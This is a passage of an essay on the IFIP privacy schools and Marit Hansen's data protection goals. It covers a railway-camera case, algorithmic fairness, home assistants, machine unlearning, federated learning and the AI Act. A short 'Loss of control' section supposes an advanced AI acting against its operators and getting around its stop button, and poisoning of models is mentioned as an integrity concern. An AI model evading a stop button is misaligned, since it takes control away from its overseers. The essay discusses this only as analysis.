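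Participants went through the case goal by goal, starting with data minimisation, which the German authorities' Standard Data Protection Model adds to the six. They found the purpose so broad that the police could track every passenger. They saw no reason to keep raw footage once the system had found neither a match nor suspicious behaviour, since nearly all of those recorded would be ordinary travellers. They also asked whether less intrusive means would do. For availability, they wanted the controller to be able to review how the automatic alerts worked, for instance through a log. But a log also contains personal data, so it should record only what is needed for the review.

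The plan also raises problems under the other goals. Reusing identity-card photographs to follow passengers breaches unlinkability, because people gave the state those photographs for a different purpose. Intervenability would require a quick remedy for a traveller whose disability the software mistakes for drunkenness.

The workshop set aside the question of whether the police could lawfully run such a system. This made sense for an exercise on risk, and the goals still led participants to suspect a conflict with the GDPR's rule that data must serve a specific purpose. In a real assessment, the controller has to examine lawfulness early, or it could spend months improving a system it has no right to operate.

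### Can law become code?

Hansen's Ispra volume also contains a challenge to this whole approach. In *Data Protection by Design*, Rommetveit, Tanas and Van Dijk (2018) identified friction between law and engineering, between organisations and the people whose data they hold, and between local and global standards. They had consulted policy makers, regulators, entrepreneurs and developers, among others. The volume's introduction, which Hansen co-wrote, lists the impossibility of "law becoming code" in the strict sense as one of their lessons.

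Article 25 illustrates the difficulty. A program needs a condition that a computer can evaluate, such as "delete after 30 days", but the article requires "appropriate" measures, and a measure may stop being appropriate after a new kind of attack or a court ruling. People can also challenge a legal decision by arguing that the rule does not fit their case, whereas a program applies the rule regardless.

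A defender of the protection goals can accept all of this. The goals identify what to examine, and people must decide how to balance them and give reasons for their decision. Intervenability is based on the assumption that automated rules will sometimes go wrong, so its measures include manual override. *Not Hardcoding but Softcoding Data Protection* (Tamò-Larrieux, Mayer and Zihlmann, 2021) discusses code that adapts to legal parameters as a technical response to the same problem.

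Recent experience supports having more than one goal. In *The ‘Privacy’ in Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, Murphy and Shrishak (2026) studied two abandoned projects, Apple's NeuralHash detection proposal and Google's Privacy Sandbox. They concluded that tools sold as protecting privacy can undermine it when their makers reduce privacy to a narrow idea of confidentiality. Checking for unlinkability, transparency and intervenability would at least raise the questions that this narrow idea leaves out.

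The goals do less to answer Pohle's objection, in *Privacy and Data Protection by Design* (2019), that a system is secure only against the threats its designers had in mind. Their choice of threats depends on their experience, knowledge of the setting and theory of privacy. A police force that thinks only of hackers could fill in all six headings for the station cameras and never list its own officers as a risk. Rubinstein, in *The trouble with Article 25 and how to fix it*, adds that Article 25 itself is out of step with privacy engineers' methods. Hansen, Jensen and Rost said in their 2015 presentation that the goals had "proven very useful" to implementers, lawyers, authorities and users, but they offered no comparison with teams that had worked without the goals.

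*Right engineering?*, a later article by van Dijk, Tanas, Charles Raab and colleagues, found that jurists and the public seemed to remain outside the network forming around data protection by design. Bieker and colleagues warned that an assessment by technical experts alone could become paternalistic, and they noted that the GDPR asks controllers to seek the views of those affected where appropriate. But they expected full public consultation to remain rare because of the time it takes, and suggested that controllers normally ask their sales or service departments or the works council instead. This may work for a supermarket, but a police force that films railway passengers has no department that could represent them.

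## What have the school and its volumes said about machine learning and AI?

The Ispra volume of 2018, the last that Hansen edited, has one chapter each on biased algorithms, home assistants such as Amazon Echo, and assistive robots. The first two raise a problem for data protection law. The law mostly gives individuals rights over data about themselves, but a system that has learned from many people's data can harm someone whose data it never held.

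### Where privacy law falls short

In *From Privacy to Algorithms’ Fairness*, Sabelli and Tallacchini (2018) argued that lawmakers had long treated almost every ethical problem of computing as a privacy problem. They thought this approach no longer worked once software began to make decisions by learning from past data.

They explained such learning with a spam filter. Nobody can write a fixed rule for spam, because people disagree about what is unwanted and senders keep changing their wording. The filter therefore learns from the messages that users mark. For each word, it uses Bayes' theorem to estimate how likely a message containing that word is to be spam:

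P(spam | word) = P(word | spam) × P(spam) / P(word)

Suppose users have sorted 1,000 messages and marked 400 as spam. The word "prize" appears in 80 of the spam messages and 4 of the others. P(word | spam) is 0.2, P(spam) is 0.4 and P(word) is 0.084, so P(spam | word) is 95.2%. A filter that uses only this word and has a 95% threshold sends every message with "prize" to the spam folder, including the four genuine ones. A real filter combines all the words and updates its figures whenever a user reports a message, but it still sends some genuine messages to spam.

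The volume's introduction, which Hansen co-wrote, gives spam filters as an example of what privacy law cannot cover. Sabelli and Tallacchini use spam filters only to show that machines repeat patterns in past data and that errors are part of the method. Their examples of harm come from policing and insurance.

More than fifty US police forces used PredPol, a program that uses the place, time and type of past crimes to predict where crime will occur. In 2016 the Human Rights Data Analysis Group compared PredPol's predictions for Oakland, California, with health department figures on illegal drug use. Drug use was much the same across the city according to those figures, but PredPol rated the areas where African Americans lived as riskier. The program had no data on race, but in many American cities an address is a good guide to race, so hiding each resident's ethnicity would have made no difference.

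The insurance example came from the computer scientist Cynthia Dwork. A clinical study of 1,000 people shows that smoking raises the risk of lung cancer, and insurers then charge all smokers more. A smoker who never took part pays the higher premium even if the researchers protected every participant's privacy, for instance with differential privacy, a method that keeps published statistics almost the same whether or not any one person is in the data. Whether that is wrong depends on what one thinks insurance is for, which privacy law does not settle.

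Sabelli and Tallacchini were also sceptical about Article 22 of the GDPR, which limits fully automated decisions that seriously affect people. They doubted that companies could explain complex or secret algorithms to the people concerned. One of their cases was Sarah Wysocki, a teacher in Washington, D.C., who lost her job in 2011 partly because of a statistical model of her pupils' progress. Neither the education department nor the company behind the model gave her a full explanation. Journalists later found that at least 70 schools in the district had cheated on the tests that supplied the model's data, so explaining the formula alone would not have revealed the problem.

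Their complaint that the GDPR mostly offers remedies after the harm is only partly fair. Participants in Hansen's workshop at the same school practised impact assessments, which take place beforehand and are not limited to privacy. The complaint is harder to answer in the PredPol case, because records that contain only the place, time and type of a crime may not count as personal data, and data protection law would then not require an assessment.

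### Why fairness is only a first step

Sabelli and Tallacchini called attempts to make algorithms fair "just the first step", because someone has to decide what fairness means. Dwork and her colleagues had proposed that an algorithm should treat similar people similarly. To apply this rule, a programmer needs a measure of similarity to determine, for example, whether two applicants with the same grades from very different schools count as similar. Dwork's group wanted a regulator or civil rights organisation to set the measure publicly.

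The dispute over COMPAS, software that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, shows why this choice matters. The news organisation ProPublica studied more than 10,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida. Among those who did not reoffend within two years, COMPAS had rated 23.5% of white defendants and 44% of Black defendants as high risk. Attempts to correct the software had failed by the time Sabelli and Tallacchini wrote, partly because of a mathematical limit. If two groups have different recorded rates of reoffending, an imperfect score cannot both mean the same probability of reoffending in each group and produce the same error rates in each. A court therefore has to choose between the two, even if the software is better programmed.

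Sabelli and Tallacchini added that developers tend to favour theories of justice that convert easily into mathematics. They thought this explained much of the appeal of John Rawls's theory in software design. They suggested participatory design, in which users share in decisions about a system from the beginning and can reverse them later.

### Assistants and robots at home

The editors of *Privacy and Identity Management* named Silvia De Conca's chapter on home assistants the best student paper at Ispra. An Echo or Google Home stores little data itself. It sends voice commands and readings from connected devices to the company's servers, where software groups people who behave alike into profiles. In De Conca's example, a listener's age and taste for jazz put them in a profile associated with drinking wine, which is a statistical guess that may be wrong about that listener.

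Such a profile also links strangers. If the listener fails to repay a loan, a bank that uses the profile may charge other people in it more. De Conca therefore described the home as one point in a network of overlapping profiles, which she compared to a snowflake, and no longer as a place closed to the outside world. She proposed making the network as a whole liable, so that regulators could spread responsibility without assigning it to one person, but admitted that this would be difficult to put into practice.

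De Conca applied the idea to a murder case in Arkansas in which prosecutors wanted records from the defendant's Amazon Echo. Amazon's lawyers at first argued that the device's replies were protected speech, partly because the software had adapted them to its owner. De Conca pointed out that the replies also drew on data from other people in the same profiles, whose interests neither side had considered.

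Heuer, Schiering and Gerndt (2018), in *Privacy and Socially Assistive Robots*, reviewed almost 60 works on robots that assist people. They sorted the robots into four types, from the purely functional to the most human-like, and looked at the privacy concerns of children, families and older adults. Researchers had paid little attention to the ethics of these robots, even though many of the intended users are vulnerable. The three returned to the subject at the Vienna school a year later with *Me and My Robot* (Heuer, Schiering and Gerndt, 2018), which is about sharing information with a robot. Kosta and four others, but not Hansen, edited the volume it appeared in.

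### Generative AI under the protection goals

The book of the 2019 school, *Data for Better Living: AI and Privacy*, was the first in the series with AI in its title. But IFIP's 2021 call was mainly about cybersecurity and included AI in only one entry, on privacy and public values, although one speaker, Rosalie Waelen, discussed facial recognition.

By 2025, after a Madrid school whose book is called *Generating Futures*, generative AI dominated the technical part of the call. The term covers systems that produce text, images or other content. IFIP listed ten technical topics for the Copenhagen school, and five of them carry the names of protection goals:

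| Protection goal | What IFIP asked researchers to work on |
|---|---|
| Transparency | Informing people about the use of their data, from text collected on the web to users' prompts; tools to detect unlawful use |
| Intervenability | Deleting personal data from existing models, for example through machine unlearning |
| Unlinkability | Anonymising personal data during training and fine-tuning |
| Confidentiality | Training on local devices, federated learning, computing on encrypted data |
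| Integrity | Preventing, detecting and correcting the "poisoning" of models or their training data |

Of the six goals, only availability is missing. This is a gap because a hospital or public office that relies on another company's model needs to know what will happen if the service fails or the company withdraws it. The other five topics were accuracy, explainability, purpose limitation, evaluation, and trustworthiness and privacy by design. Accuracy takes on a new meaning with language models, which can invent false statements about real people that appear in no database.

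Hansen and her colleagues probably influenced the list. "Intervenability" is a rare word outside their work, and both she and Bieker sat on the Copenhagen committees. But this is an inference, as IFIP credits nobody for the list. The organisers could just as well have taken the terms from the German authorities' Standard Data Protection Model.

For the 2026 school in Leuven, IFIP kept all ten topics but cut most of the explanations, including the reference to unlearning. Four topics still mention AI or generative models. The example under unlinkability is now the EU Digital Identity Wallet, an app for holding official credentials, a return to the subject of the ABC4Trust workshops in Patras. The organisers also invited papers on the EU's plan to simplify its digital laws.

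### Deleting a person from a model

Of the five pairings, intervenability and machine unlearning is probably the hardest to put into practice. A company can find a customer's record in a database and delete it, but a trained language model has no such record. Each training document slightly changes a huge number of the model's numerical settings, called parameters, and the effects of different documents overlap, so nobody can simply pick out the parameters that hold one person's address.

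The surest way to remove a person's data from a model is to retrain it from scratch without that data, but for a large model this is far too expensive to repeat for every request. Cheaper methods adjust the trained model until it stops producing the information, but their success is difficult to verify. A model that no longer gives someone's address in reply to one question may still contain it, and a differently worded question or further training can bring it back.

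A strict test would compare the adjusted model with one trained without the data, but that requires the expensive retraining the company wanted to avoid. Unlearning also doesn't change copies of the model that people have already downloaded. It can create a confidentiality risk too, because someone with both the old and new versions may be able to work out what the company removed. A data protection authority would therefore have good reason to ask for evidence before accepting unlearning as erasure.

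Anonymising the data before training would avoid much of this trouble, but it is difficult. Sabelli and Tallacchini recalled that Netflix released about 100 million film ratings by 480,000 users in 2006, with numbers in place of names. Two researchers at the University of Texas then showed that they could identify users by comparing the ratings with public reviews on the Internet Movie Database. Text from the web is even harder to anonymise, because a person's job, town and illness may identify them even if no name appears.

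### What participants presented in Copenhagen

The organisers asked for work on generative AI, but they mostly got papers on other things. None of the 21 titles in the contents list of *Privacy and Identity Management* mentions generative AI or unlearning. Three name other AI subjects, and two more deal with facial and iris recognition.

Sargam Gupta and Vicenç Torra wrote about federated learning, one of the techniques that IFIP had listed under confidentiality. It lets several parties train a model together without pooling their data:

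1. A central server sends the current model to each participant, such as a phone or a hospital.
2. Each participant trains the model on its own data.
3. The participants send back the changes to the model, but not the data.
4. The server combines the changes into a new model and starts the next round.

The changes can still reveal something about the data behind them, so participants often add random noise before sending them. More noise gives better protection but a less accurate model. Gupta and Torra's system, Fed-PUP, offers "personalized user privacy". This is attractive because a single setting for everyone either leaves the most cautious users with too little protection or reduces accuracy by adding extra noise for users who would have accepted less protection.

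In 2017, Sabelli and Tallacchini could point to little more than proposals, such as the French data protection authority's recommendation of a national platform for auditing algorithms. By 2025, there were enough AI auditing frameworks for Derya Sözen Esen to review those published since 2023, looking for their blind spots and for a way to unite them. An audit can only check a system against some standard, so someone still has to decide whose idea of fairness to apply.

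Halid Kayhan wrote about software that helps doctors make decisions. At the school, he asked whether explanations produced after the software makes a prediction help doctors and patients decide together or create new risks. For the book, he changed the title to refer to a trade-off between privacy, explainability and accuracy. For example, an explanation that shows a doctor a similar earlier case may expose another patient, while a simpler model is easier to explain but may miss more illnesses. Zwingelberg and Hansen had found the same conflict between transparency and unlinkability in identity cards, and Kayhan's trade-off adds accuracy to it.

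Torra also presented a paper with Jed Boufaied on explanations and privacy, but it is not in the book. The book also doesn't include a talk by Meem Arafat Manab and Victor Gonzalez Castro on private information as part of a language model's knowledge of language, which was one of the closest matches to the call. The published volume therefore covers less of the school's work on AI than the programme does.

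### The AI Act and the GDPR

In his Copenhagen keynote, Andrej Savin of Copenhagen Business School compared the GDPR with the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence. He described the AI Act as product safety law, with requirements that depend on a system's risk and apply before it reaches the market. The GDPR covers any personal data used to train the system. Savin thought the GDPR would often be the heavier burden. This is plausible, because most of the AI Act's requirements apply only to high-risk systems, while the GDPR applies to nearly all processing of personal data.

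The two laws also place duties on different parties. The AI Act puts most of the obligations on a system's developer, while the GDPR binds the organisation that uses it, which Hansen had objected to in her Karlstad chapter. Her authority, the ULD, repeated this criticism in its 2026 report, where it described a "manufacturer gap" and partly blamed it for how poorly organisations used the two years they had to prepare for the GDPR. The AI Act partly closes this gap, but only for AI.

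### Loss of control

The school treats AI mainly as a matter of data protection, fairness and accountability. Some AI researchers also worry that an advanced system could act against its operators' wishes and that the operators could no longer stop it. No chapter title in the Ispra or Copenhagen volumes mentions this risk, and IFIP did not list it as a topic for 2025 or 2026. The title of Waelen's 2021 talk includes "loss of informational control", but this refers to people losing control over information about themselves.

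This is not surprising for a school on privacy and identity. The protection goals do touch on the problem, though, because a stop button is a typical measure for intervenability. Hansen and her co-authors were thinking of organisations that fail to provide one. A system that could get around its stop button would also fall short of intervenability, but the goals include no method for finding this out in advance.

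### Hansen's recent statements on AI

Hansen's recent public statements on AI also concern law and the power that data give their holders. In April 2025 she presented her annual report for 2024. According to the accompanying press release, ULD's *Datenschutzbericht 2025* (2025), organisations needed a great deal of advice on new EU rules, including those on AI.

She was more pointed in her foreword to the 2026 report. "Data are power", she wrote, citing the US immigration authority ICE, which uses smart glasses and body cameras with facial recognition to check people's faces against databases. This resembles the railway case she and her colleagues set their students in 2017, except that officers now wear the cameras. The report also has a section on a bill from Schleswig-Holstein's government to introduce facial recognition and data analysis for the police.

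The ULD argued that technical progress, especially in AI, calls for constant action and that the EU's new AI rules must be balanced with data protection law. Its work in 2025 included a guide to auditing AI, produced with the state's court of auditors, and guidance on systems that look up documents before answering a question.

AI may also be adding to the authority's workload. Written complaints rose by about 40% in 2025, from 1,628 to 2,276. The ULD attributed the rise to greater public awareness and possibly to AI, since some people apparently ask a chatbot for advice and can have it write the complaint too. It did not estimate how many complaints came about this way.
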